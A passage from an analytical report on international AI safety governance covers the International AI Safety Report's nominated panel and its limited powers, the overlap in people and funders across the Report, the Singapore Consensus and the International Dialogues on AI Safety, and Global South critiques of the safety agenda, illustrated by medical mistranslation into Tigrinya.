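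Singapore's government has taken the idea of mutual interest further. In September 2026 it joined the EU and 19 other countries in calling for international oversight of frontier AI. The Straits Times reported that Singapore was the only Asian country to join, and that neither China nor the United States took part. Days later its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. He suggested starting with scientific cooperation, comparable tests and quick reports of serious incidents, and wanted every country to have a meaningful role, not only those with the most advanced models (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*).

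On 28 October the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he wanted lessons from serious failures to reach other countries and companies. His proposal follows the aviation example in the Consensus. The Consensus may have helped make the idea familiar in Singapore, where the same officials worked on both editions, but after the summer's break-ins many governments had reason to consider it. The scheme will be most useful if American and Chinese developers, who have the most to lose from disclosure, report to it.

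## What could the International AI Safety Report's nominated panel decide?

Of the three efforts, only the Report includes people formally nominated by governments. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus spoke only for themselves. The Report's Expert Advisory Panel also covers a much wider range of countries than the Dialogues or the Singapore meetings. Its members can comment on the text and put objections on record, but they cannot change it, because the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, makes the final decision.

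### The rules

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document published three months after the Bletchley summit. The panel advises Bengio on the Report's content, but he has the final say on what it covers, who writes it and how it is worded. He also appoints the senior advisers, well-known researchers who guide the writers. The panel must meet at least twice while the writers prepare each report, and Bengio chairs the meetings.

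When panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat must try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides. The members then receive a near-final version of the report, and the most that anyone who still objects can do is ask for a note in a footnote or an appendix.

According to the UK government (2025), the participating countries kept Bengio as Chair for 2025 and agreed that Britain would continue providing the secretariat until the Report has a long-term international home. So governments had some say over who ran the process. The UK government also says the panel agreed the rules with Bengio, but it announced the rules together with the list of members, so it is less clear that the panel had much say over them.

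In that announcement the UK government said the principles drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. But governments have much less power over the Report than over the IPCC. They help choose the IPCC's authors and must approve its summaries, whereas for the Report they nominate reviewers.

Descriptions of the panel's job have varied. The UK government wrote that the panel had "overseen" the interim version of May 2024. By October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) were writing in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two short updates, that the panel "provided technical feedback only". Bengio and colleagues repeated this wording in the November update, as did Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second full edition. The later wording is closer to the rules. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website is less clear, because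 it mentions over 100 contributors and then credits "these independent experts" with full discretion over the content. In the edition itself, only the writing team has that discretion, under Bengio's leadership.

The 2024 rules cover only the interim version and the January 2025 edition. The government meant to review them before any further report, but up to July 2025 its web page on the panel shows only a new list of members, not new rules. For the 2026 edition, the best guide is the report's own description of its process.

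### A draft on its way to print

Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the writing of the previous edition, advised Bengio during this phase. He chose a narrower scope "following extensive consultation", but his foreword doesn't identify the people he consulted.

The panel may have had its greatest influence at this early stage, because a nominee who persuades the Chair to include a subject changes the report more than one who corrects twenty sentences. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, thanks the members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and then for their comments on the full draft. But Bengio doesn't give an example of a subject that the panel added or removed.

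After planning, two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, took over with three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then combined the chapters into one draft and sent it to the panel, the senior advisers, and some companies and civil-society groups.

A government's nominee therefore sees the complete text at the same stage as OpenAI or Anthropic, and has the same right to comment. In 2024, Bengio kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, but he then asked for their evidence because they do much of the relevant research. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, and 18 reviewed the 2026 edition.

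The number of civil-society organisations reviewing the Report also grew, from 19 to 30. The new ones included the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia and NASSCOM, the association of India's software industry. Two African companies, Digital Umuganda and Qhala, joined the industry reviewers. Zhipu, the only Chinese company to review the 2025 edition, was no longer among them. The Report has widened participation most at the review stage, where people comment on a draft that others have written.

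The writers and the Chair then consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". They also judge what is appropriate.

In a hypothetical case, Kenya's nominee reads the chapter on reliability and thinks it should cover mistranslation in clinics where patients speak Swahili. She sends a comment, the secretariat collates it with everyone else's, and a writer looks for evidence. There may be hardly any, because the literature neglects poorer countries, as it does on climate. The writer can then reject the comment in good faith, because the report surveys published research. In 2024 the nominee could have asked for a note at the back of the report. In the 2026 edition's account of its process, comments are the last step before the writers decide, and there is no mention of such notes.

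Under the rules, the secretariat collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, helps to recruit writers and advises Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers. In 2026 nine of its members came from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila. This gives Britain staff who see every comment, while a country such as Rwanda has one nominee who submits some. Nobody has publicly accused the secretariat of steering the text. But the IPCC's support units did similar work, and Hughes found that they helped the countries that housed them to dominate the reports.

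After an edition is published, the members of Bengio's panel are also meant to "share and promote" its findings in their own countries, according to the official list of July 2025.

### Who has a seat

Every country that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit in autumn 2023 could nominate one member of the panel, as could the UN, the EU and, from the January 2025 edition, the OECD. Seventeen of the 30 countries are outside the West, defined here as Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Those 17 include Israel, Türkiye and rich Asian countries such as Japan. Nine of the 30 are European, while three are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three are Latin American (Brazil, Chile and Mexico).

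The rules call for a review of the membership after each AI safety summit. After the Seoul and Paris summits, the panel added the OECD but no new countries. South Africa, Egypt, Argentina, Pakistan and Vietnam are among those that never had a nominee. Britain's invitations to a two-day meeting determined who would review the world's main survey of AI risk for years afterwards, though Britain probably did not intend this.

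Each government chooses its own nominee, and most chose an official. The table sorts the July 2025 list by the post each member held.

| Post held | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Government or state agency | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, US |
| International body | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
| University or research institute | 7 | Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain |
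| Between government and research | 4 | Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |
| Company | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
| Vacant | 2 | Australia, Philippines |

The government's list describes the South Korean member, Lee Kyoung Mu, as technical adviser to the "Honourable Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", which is exactly the title of the Nigerian member, Olubunmi Ajala. This must be a copying mistake, because Bengio lists Lee at Seoul National University in the January 2025 edition, so the table counts him there.

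Other members are harder to classify. Canada's Mona Nemer is a scientist who advises the government, and the table counts her as an official. Italy's Andrea Monti was listed under a university in the interim version and, eight months later, as a legal expert for a government undersecretary. Even if the doubtful cases are counted as non-officials, officials hold more than half of the expert panel's filled seats. Their posts range from a UN under-secretary-general to an associate project manager in the UAE. Türkiye nominated the head of its industry ministry's department for European Union and foreign relations.

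An official inside a ministry can take the findings to a minister, but a professor of computer science is better placed to argue back when a writer replies that the evidence for a claim is weak. Five of the seven academics came from outside the West (Brazil, Chile, China, India and South Korea). None of the three African members worked at a university.

Six of the panel's 33 seats also changed hands or fell vacant between January and July 2025, while Bengio was planning the next edition. One was Australia's, which Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the country's national science agency, later filled, according to the Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

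### Who writes

The panel's geographic mix looks very different from that of the people who write the report. The next table uses the same definition of the West and classifies people by the institution listed beside their names. "Writers" includes the leads.

| | Interim version, 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| of whom at institutions outside the West | 2 | 2 | 1 |
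| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| of whom at institutions outside the West | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Countries with a nominee on the panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| of which outside the West | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The two writers in the earlier versions were Leila Khalatbari of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. Only Ng remained in 2026. The four senior advisers that year were Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and Alvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. The earlier seven also included Alice Oh of KAIST in South Korea, Olubayo Adekanmbi from Nigeria, and Pascale Fung, whom the table counts at her Hong Kong university because she advised on the Report before moving to Meta. No adviser in 2026 was at an African institution.

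The table classifies people by institution rather than nationality, so it puts a Kenyan who works in Washington in the West. Counting by birthplace or citizenship would probably give a more varied picture, since American and British universities employ people from many countries. Institutions still matter for this survey because they influence which colleagues a writer asks and which problems come up at work.

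The gap is wide however it is measured. About 3% of the 2026 writers were at institutions outside the West, while 42% of the authors of the IPCC's coming assessment work in the Global South. The comparison slightly favours the IPCC, which has had decades to improve. The IPCC also expects every chapter to have an author from a developing country, whereas Bengio's rules call for a "breadth of views" and, "where relevant", a diversity of backgrounds, which he can satisfy in many ways. He has a fair case on breadth of views, since Sayash Kapoor was among the writers and Arvind Narayanan among the senior advisers, and both are prominent critics of exaggerated claims about AI.

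The author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the writing look more international than it was. Its 92 names match the total of the Chair, his two advisers, the 33 writers, the 24 senior advisers and the panel's 32 seats. The panel, about a third of the list, gave only technical feedback. By institution or nominating country, 22 of the 92 listed authors come from outside the West. Without the panel, the figure is 5 of 60.

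### One objector

The only dissent on record is in Bengio's interim report, which ends with a page headed "Differing views". Both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee.

Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative". Although the text stated that the future of AI is not fixed, he thought the language could leave readers with the impression that things would go badly whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of it. He also wanted later versions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to cover regulation as well as technical fixes. He called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments carried out before a system is built or deployed a significant omission.

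Neither full edition lists such a page in its table of contents. The rules also permit footnotes, which would not appear there, but Bengio and his colleagues do not point to any. The 2025 edition also had no section under the headings Seoighe asked for, and the 2026 edition moved away from some of his concerns when it narrowed its scope.

The only country that used this right was a rich European one, and none of the nominees from Africa, Asia or Latin America did. The most favourable explanation is that the writers dealt with everyone's objections before the near-final draft. In 2024 Bengio promised improvements, including more on the unequal spread of AI's benefits around the world, and these may have satisfied members. Members may also have had objections but kept quiet. Some may have lacked the confidence to object, a problem that the IPCC's survey also found, and an official might need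 a ministry's permission before putting the country's name to a complaint. The formula about technical feedback gives members a further reason not to dissent, since they have less to object to if the panel endorses nothing.

Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right because the comments aren't public. The 2024 rules require the process to be "open and publicly known", but they don't require anyone to publish drafts, comments or replies. If the secretariat published the comments and replies, as the IPCC does, readers could see how many comments the Indonesian nominee sent and how they were handled.

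### The American seat

Saif Khan, of the US Department of Commerce, held the US seat on the panel for the interim version and the January 2025 edition. The Trump administration at first kept the seat, which Abby Warren, a senior lawyer in the same department, held in July 2025. The panel still had 30 countries in the October and November updates. In February 2026 it had 29, with only the United States missing.

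Bengio confirmed to the press that the American government had declined to back the new edition, though it had given feedback on earlier versions. It remains unclear whether officials disliked the content or were pulling out of another international effort. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for an explanation.

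The episode is the best test of the panel's power so far. The United States, which has more leading AI developers than any other country, saw drafts, commented, and then withdrew. The Report still came out two weeks before the Delhi summit for which Bengio had prepared it. An IPCC summary could hardly have been published this way, because it needs a consensus of governments. American researchers also continued to work on the Report. Eleven of the 33 writers were at American universities or research groups, and they had far more influence over the text than any government's nominee.

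*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Report's Office of the Chair, describes the edition as "backed by" the panel and gives a combined total of over 30 for the countries and organisations that sent nominees. The exact figures are 29 countries and three organisations. This is easily misread as "backed by 30 countries", and journalists wrote something close to it.

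A government's backing means only that it nominated someone, that person had the chance to comment, and the government let its name stay on the list. The panel endorses no policy, and a disclaimer warns that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China is on the list because it nominated Zeng Yi, so the Report is poor evidence that Beijing accepts its chapter on loss of control, or that Saudi Arabia or Brazil does. The American refusal shows only that being listed means something, because a government can keep its name off.

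Ministers can give their own views in the forewords. In 2024 South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, hoped for ways of reducing risk that would suit "both developed and developing countries". In 2026 India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion, fair access to computing power and data, and openness of models. Both spoke for countries that hosted a summit, and neither needed the writers' agreement.

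### The case for a weak panel

In both the 2024 and 2025 forewords, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to "complete independence" for the writers. He has good reasons. Governments have interfered with the IPCC's wording, and AI is a more awkward subject for them than climate because the companies under discussion are national champions. A Report that needed everyone's consent might never get it, because Washington and Beijing would have to accept its wording on open-weight models, and the Gulf states and Europe would have to accept its wording on surveillance.

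Independence also lets the writers work quickly. They finished the January 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced early results from its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier system on several difficult tests, and Bengio added a note about it under his own name. He could not have done so if thirty governments had needed to approve the wording. Independence also made the two updates later that year possible. An IPCC assessment takes five years or more, and a survey of AI that took so long would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

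But governments can disown the Report more easily than an IPCC summary, which they have negotiated and accepted. A minister who dislikes a finding in the Report can truthfully say that his country never agreed to it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a middle course for the UN's scientific panel, which was still being planned. An advisory council could change the wording of a report if two-thirds of the council approved each amendment. The council would also approve the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote, and members could have dissenting opinions noted. The Oxford group admitted that this might differ from the practice of scientific panels such as the IPCC, but thought it could suit a body whose subject extends well beyond science.

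On a council with the 32 seats of the Report's 2026 panel, an amendment would need 22 votes. The 17 countries outside the West would have to win over five other members, and the 12 Western countries would be seven votes short even with the support of the UN, the EU and the OECD. Neither group could rewrite the text alone, and newcomers would have real bargaining power for the first time. However, any eleven members could block the whole report. Voting is also a strange way to settle whether an AI system can find flaws in software, though it is reasonable for choosing which harms deserve a chapter. Giving the panel a vote on the scope and leaving the findings to the writers would avoid most of the danger. The vote on scope would only formalise what Bengio says happened informally in 2024.

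The argument for independence explains why the panel is weak, but not why almost all the writers work in North America and Europe. Bengio appoints the writers himself, so he could have chosen ten from Nairobi, São Paulo or Bangalore without giving any government a say over the text. Time, money and the English-language literature would have made that harder, as they do at the IPCC. But he already had possible candidates among the reviewers, because Brazil, Chile, China, India and South Korea had sent him professors.

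## Do the same people and funders stand behind all three?

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report, co-founded the Dialogues and helps steer the Singapore Consensus. Six other people have a named role in all three efforts, and 34 more have a role in two. The known funders overlap much less. An American foundation has helped fund the Dialogues, while the governments of Singapore and Britain ran the other two.

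### Who appears more than once

The table sorts these 41 people by where their institution is. It covers the signatories of the first four Dialogue statements, as listed in International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and everyone named in either edition of the Consensus. It also covers the Chair, writers, advisers, panel members and secretariat of the Report's two full editions. The panel members' names come from the January 2025 edition.

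| Institution in | All three | Dialogues and Consensus | Dialogues and Report | Consensus and Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (12) | Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin | Hu Naying, Lu Chaochao, Pan Xudong, Tian Tian, Brian Tse, Xu Wei, Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang | | Kwan Yee Ng |
| Singapore (3) | | Kwok-Yan Lam, Ong Chen Hui | | Denise Wong |
| United States (11) | Stuart Russell, Dawn Song | Adam Gleave, Fynn Heide, Dan Hendrycks, Saad Siddiqui, Max Tegmark | Ed Felten | Stephen Casper, Shayne Longpre, Julian Michael |
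| United Kingdom (6) | | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Robert Trager | Elizabeth Seger | Ben Bucknall, David Dalrymple, Freya Hempleman |
| Canada (5) | Yoshua Bengio, Benjamin Prud'homme | | Geoffrey Hinton | Jonathan Barry, Sören Mindermann |
| Rest of Europe (2) | | Sebastian Hallensleben | | Malcolm Murray |
| OECD or independent (2) | | Karine Perset | | Stephen Clare |
| Total (41) | 7 | 19 | 3 | 12 |

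The table leaves out people who only reviewed the Report. Including them would put Gleave, Hendrycks and Ó hÉigeartaigh in all three efforts.

Fifteen of these regulars work outside the West, as defined for the Report's panel. About 120 people from non-Western institutions appear on the lists, so roughly one in eight is a regular. The total is approximate because some affiliations on the 2026 Singapore list are missing or hard to place. The share of regulars among Western names is about the same, so by headcount alone the non-Western participants were no more closed a group than the Western ones.

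The overlap varies widely between efforts, though. Nearly half of the Dialogues' non-Western signatories (13 of 27) appear in another effort, but only 5 of the 26 non-Western names in the Report do. Governments nominated 17 of those 26, and only two of the 17, Zeng Yi and Singapore's Denise Wong, appear in another effort. Government nomination brought in people the other efforts' organisers had not invited.

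All 15 non-Western regulars work in China or Singapore. Nobody at an institution in Africa, India, Latin America, Japan or South Korea has a role in two of the three efforts.

### Where the regulars sit

The same people hold many of the senior positions. Six of the eight members of Singapore's 2025 planning committee had signed a Dialogue statement. Eight of the 14 members of the 2026 committee had also signed one, including all four founders of the Dialogues. Of the five Chinese members in 2026, only Zhou Bowen had never signed one, and his laboratory had co-hosted the Shanghai Dialogue.

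The Report draws on the same group. Its two senior advisers from mainland China, Yao and Zhang, co-founded the Dialogues. Its only writer from the mainland, Kwan Yee Ng, works for Concordia AI, whose founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement and sits on the Singapore Consensus committee. A Chinese expert who disagreed with this group would have had few ways into a senior position unless Beijing nominated them to the panel.

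Regulars also stayed with the Report longer. The January 2025 edition had nine writers and senior advisers at non-Western institutions. All three regulars among them (Yao, Zhang and Ng) were still listed in 2026, but four of the other six were not. This is weak evidence that personal connections kept people on the list, because the numbers are small and two of the four who left had changed jobs.

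The Report and the Consensus share writers, so a risk that appears in both has not necessarily been identified by two independent groups. Mindermann was scientific lead of the first full edition of the Report, and Casper helped to write both editions. They also coordinated the writing of both editions of the Consensus, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. The first Consensus drew on the Report, and three of the seven writing coordinators of the 2026 edition (Casper, Mindermann and Ng) had worked on the Report too. Song and colleagues described the Report as "backed by 33 governments", apparently counting the UN, the EU and the OECD as governments.

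People have moved in both directions between the Dialogues and the Singapore meetings. Tse, Hendrycks, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Xu Wei of Tsinghua attended the Singapore meeting in April 2025 and signed their first Dialogue statement three months later. Pan Xudong of Fudan University and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology signed a Dialogue statement in Shanghai and then contributed to the second Singapore edition. People who do well at one meeting seem to have a good chance of being invited to the next.

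### Who hosted and paid for the Dialogues

FAR.AI organised the Ditchley Park meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked on that meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum. At first the Forum was a "fiscally sponsored project", meaning that FAR.AI, an established charity, was legally responsible for the Forum and handled its money.

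FAR.AI gives the latter half of 2024 as one date for the Forum's independence, but it announced the completed move on 1 May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Singapore Conference on AI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a profile from the previous week's meeting in Singapore, still describes the Forum as fiscally sponsored. The separation probably took several months.

The hosts were often participants too. The president of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, signed its statement. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the 2025 meeting with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and five of the 15 Chinese signatories that year worked at one of the two. Tsinghua AIR lists the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host in London. Robert Trager, the Initiative's director, had signed three of the earlier statements. Co-hosting gave Chinese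 institutions a share in running the Dialogues, which they would not have had as guests of an American charity. It also helped the hosts' staff become signatories.

The only donations with published amounts come from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, an American philanthropy. It gave the Forum $300,000 for the Dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 for "core support" in 2026, according to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Recipients can usually decide how to spend core support.

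The rest of the funding is undisclosed. In their accounts of the meetings, the organisers rule out money from corporate AI laboratories, but they do not name donors, give a budget or explain how they split the costs with their partners. Outsiders cannot tell who paid for Ditchley Park, Beijing or Venice, or whether the Chinese hosts paid for Shanghai. The Forum is breaking no rule, because American law lets public charities keep their donors' names confidential. Private foundations must publish their grants, which is why Packard's are on record while gifts from individuals might not be.

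Packard's support is tiny compared with the budget of the British AI institute. But a small charity that depends on a few donors may be more influenced by their wishes than a large one. If an American donor withdrew because it disliked meetings with Chinese officials, the series might struggle to replace the money. There is no sign that any donor has tried to influence a statement or a guest list.

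### Two governments as hosts

Singapore's government convened both meetings behind the Consensus. Four of the seven members of the 2026 secretariat came from its media and technology regulator, IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute. The Institute, an American non-profit headed by Max Tegmark, is best known for organising the 2023 pause letter, which Zeng signed. Seven people on the 2026 list gave it as an affiliation, including Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

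The lists of people behind the two editions of the Singapore Consensus include no sponsors. The Singapore government presumably paid for the meetings, but it is unclear whether it also paid for flights or for the time of the two outside organisations, a campaign group and a Beijing consultancy. If they donated their staff's time, they funded the Consensus in a small way. Their contribution also brought them closer to the text than most contributors were.

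The British government started the Report and owns the copyright. The January 2025 edition is part of a British ministry's numbered research series, and in it Bengio thanked the government for "outstanding operational support". Government officials share the secretariat with Mila. Neither list of contributors shows what the Report cost, who pays for Mila's share, or whether the writers were paid.

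No known donor supports all three efforts directly, but a foundation could support them indirectly through salaries. Staff of Epoch AI, Forethought, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and research groups like these often depend on grants. A foundation that funds a researcher's job also funds her time on the Report, although the Report doesn't name it. The same would apply to the non-profit staff who went to Singapore. Tracing this money would mean going through the accounts of dozens of organisations, some of which don't publish their donors.

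### What the companies contributed

No AI company is known to have funded any of the three efforts, but companies were most closely involved in writing the Singapore Consensus. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, contributed to it in 2025 and joined its steering committee in 2026. Developers also supplied material for its companion report on AI agents. For the International AI Safety Report, companies only reviewed drafts, and no writer or senior adviser in 2026 listed an AI developer as an employer.

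Listed affiliations can leave out company ties. The 2025 Singapore list gives Dan Hendrycks's affiliation as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Three months later he signed the Shanghai statement as director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. The 2026 Singapore list gives only the Center, so whether he is counted as company staff depends on which list is used.

Some philanthropists support both the Dialogues' circle and the companies' own safety projects. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Packard, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences among the backers of a research fund connected to the Forum. Schmidt Sciences also sent a contributor to Singapore in 2025. A separate organisation administers the fund, which is not known to have given money to any of the three efforts. The overlap shows only that a few rich donors are interested in this small field.

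### Gatekeepers or go-betweens?

A sceptic could say that a small Western-funded circle decided which non-Western experts to include. Western scientists and charities started the Dialogues, the only identified donor is American, and Britain drew up the list of countries that nominate the Report's panel. Bengio picks the Report's writers and senior advisers. His Chinese advisers co-founded the Dialogues with him, and he already knew them and agreed with them about the dangers of AI.

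Some evidence weakens the sceptic's case. Two of the four founders of the Dialogues are Chinese and had high standing at home before they met Bengio's circle through the Dialogues. Chinese institutions hosted one of the meetings, and an Asian government organised the Consensus. The circle also kept growing inside China. Eight of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai had not signed before, and the staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei who contributed in Singapore in 2026 appear on none of the other lists.

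Defenders can argue that talks between rivals have to begin with a few people who know one another. A scientist will admit in private that her country's laboratories have a problem only if she trusts the others not to use it against her, and that trust is hard to build when the participants change at every meeting. Noema compares the Dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties. Cyrus Eaton, a rich North American industrialist, paid for the first conference in 1957, and Soviet scientists still found the meetings useful.

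But the treaties also show the risk of relying on a small group. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others to do without them. India has always refused to sign, partly because it considers this unfair. Other countries could object in the same way to frontier AI rules agreed between American and Chinese experts, especially if they hope to build such systems later.

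The need for trust is a good explanation for why the same Chinese scientists keep reappearing, and seems more plausible than a plan to exclude their critics, but it doesn't explain why others are absent. Brazil and India nominated the computer scientists André de Carvalho of the University of São Paulo and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras to the Report's panel. Bengio has chaired meetings of that panel, so he could have got to know them. Neither is on any list from Singapore or the first four Dialogues, although adding two professors to a meeting of a hundred people would hardly have damaged trust between China and the United States.

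Some organisations from outside China and the West have begun to take part in two of the three efforts, though in lesser roles. Digital Futures Lab in India, AI Safety Asia and the Abu Dhabi company G42 all reviewed the 2026 edition of the Report and sent someone to the second Singapore meeting. Pan and Hu signed one statement in Shanghai and, within a year, contributed in Singapore, so the next lists of participants should show whether people from India and the Gulf can take the same route.

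## Did wider participation change which risks were studied?

Critics in Africa, Latin America and the Pacific say that scientists new to AI safety panels could comment freely but had no influence over what the panels studied. In their view, organisers invited these newcomers to discuss a frontier AI agenda that others had already set.

### Model risks and deployment risks

Liz Orembo (2026) makes the criticism most clearly in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise once people use it. Model risks include a system deceiving its testers or helping to make a biological weapon. Deployment risks include credit-scoring software that shuts informal workers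 out of loans, or a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse.

Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in another country because its surroundings are different. In a country with a curious press, a staffed regulator and working courts, somebody may read a developer's report on its model's faults and force the company to act. Where these institutions are weak, the same report may achieve nothing. Orembo thinks many safety proposals rest on the unstated assumption that such institutions are strong. She still calls frontier risks legitimate concerns.

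At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the safety session was about making national rules compatible, so it skipped the earlier question of what safety means. A delegate from Pakistan complained that a few countries and companies were writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about AI's risks. This is a particular problem for the International AI Safety Report, which surveys existing research.

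### Critics with different agendas

The critics do not all want the same thing. In 2025 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, began a series of articles and events to "counter Western-centric assumptions in AI safety" (*AI Safety and the Global Majority*). Five contributors spoke at the launch webinar, and the transcript, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), shows that their views differed widely.

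Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori student at an Australian university, made the harshest criticism, saying that the AI safety movement had failed because it focused on undefined futures while data centres used up water and electricity in the Pacific. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted a broad definition of AI safety that covered the absence of Creole and Indigenous languages, threats to call-centre jobs and dependence on foreign systems.

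Maia Levy Daniel, who covered Latin America, said that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety". Bills in the region deal mostly with bias, transparency, privacy and human oversight. Her main complaint was that the bills rarely explain what companies must do. She made an exception for Brazil's, which followed three years of discussion.

Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, who spoke for Africa, defined AI safety as research and action to prevent harm to society from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow. Many researchers in London or San Francisco would accept that definition. Chege wanted African countries to have the means to work on AI safety, and listed shortages of computing power, electricity and funding.

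Young activists have drawn up an agenda too. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, wrote to the governments about to meet at the Paris summit. Their eight signatories came from Bangladesh, Ghana, India, Kenya, Lebanon, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, all through local branches of Encode, a youth advocacy group. They had five objectives:

- AI safety institutes in the Global South
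- a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention
- responsible use of AI for the UN's development goals
- human-rights assessments before AI systems are put into use
- less linguistic and cultural bias in models

The second objective concerns weapons that could kill large numbers of people, so the activists did care about catastrophe. They feared that countries with weak institutions and frequent wars would become testing grounds. Yet the Report has no section on such weapons, probably because many of them do not rely on general-purpose AI.

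Podar and colleagues also argue that poorer countries have knowledge that richer ones need. Their strongest example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, which lifted 194,000 households out of poverty but also exposed its users to new kinds of fraud and opaque prices. Kenyan officials had to address these problems before anyone else did.

One paper gives three possible reasons why countries miss safety summits: nobody invited them, they lack the staff, or the agenda has too little to do with their concerns. It offers no evidence on which matters most. It proposes asking absent governments for comments after each summit, along with ideas for the next one. Comments on a finished declaration would change little, but a real chance to propose subjects would directly address the complaint about the agenda.

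### An antibiotic in Tigrinya

Medical translation is an example of what the missing research would study. A nurse in Addis Ababa who speaks Amharic might ask a chatbot to translate a discharge note for a mother who reads only Tigrinya, a language of northern Ethiopia and Eritrea. The note tells her to give her child an antibiotic twice a day for seven days. The translation could be fluent but use the Tigrinya word for "insecticide" in place of "antibiotic", and the nurse, who cannot read Tigrinya, would hand it over without noticing the error. The mother might then throw the medicine away or conclude that the hospital told her to give her child poison.

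The scene is invented but the mistake is not. Orembo reports that the UN's scientific panel found machines mistranslating antibiotics as insecticides.

Before releasing the chatbot, its developer probably checked whether it would help people build weapons or break into computers, and whether it would mislead its testers. None of these checks involves a Tigrinya prescription. The developer would also have tested translation, but only in languages with suitable test material. *OpenWHO* (2025), a paper that introduces a collection of professionally translated health documents, reports that little such material exists for health translation. The exceptions it names are a set of texts about Covid-19 and a set of health articles in five African languages.

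Adding Tigrinya to the test might not be enough, because somebody also has to look at the Tigrinya score separately and care about it. Suppose the model translates 97% of sentences acceptably in other languages and 80% in Tigrinya, and that one test sentence in a thousand is in Tigrinya. The poor Tigrinya result lowers the overall score by less than 0.02 percentage points.

In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that a publicly available system made when translating medical text into Amharic and Tigrinya. They also tested two precautions a hospital could take: rewording the original sentence and translating by way of a related language. They found that neither reduced the clinical risk if the underlying model translated poorly.

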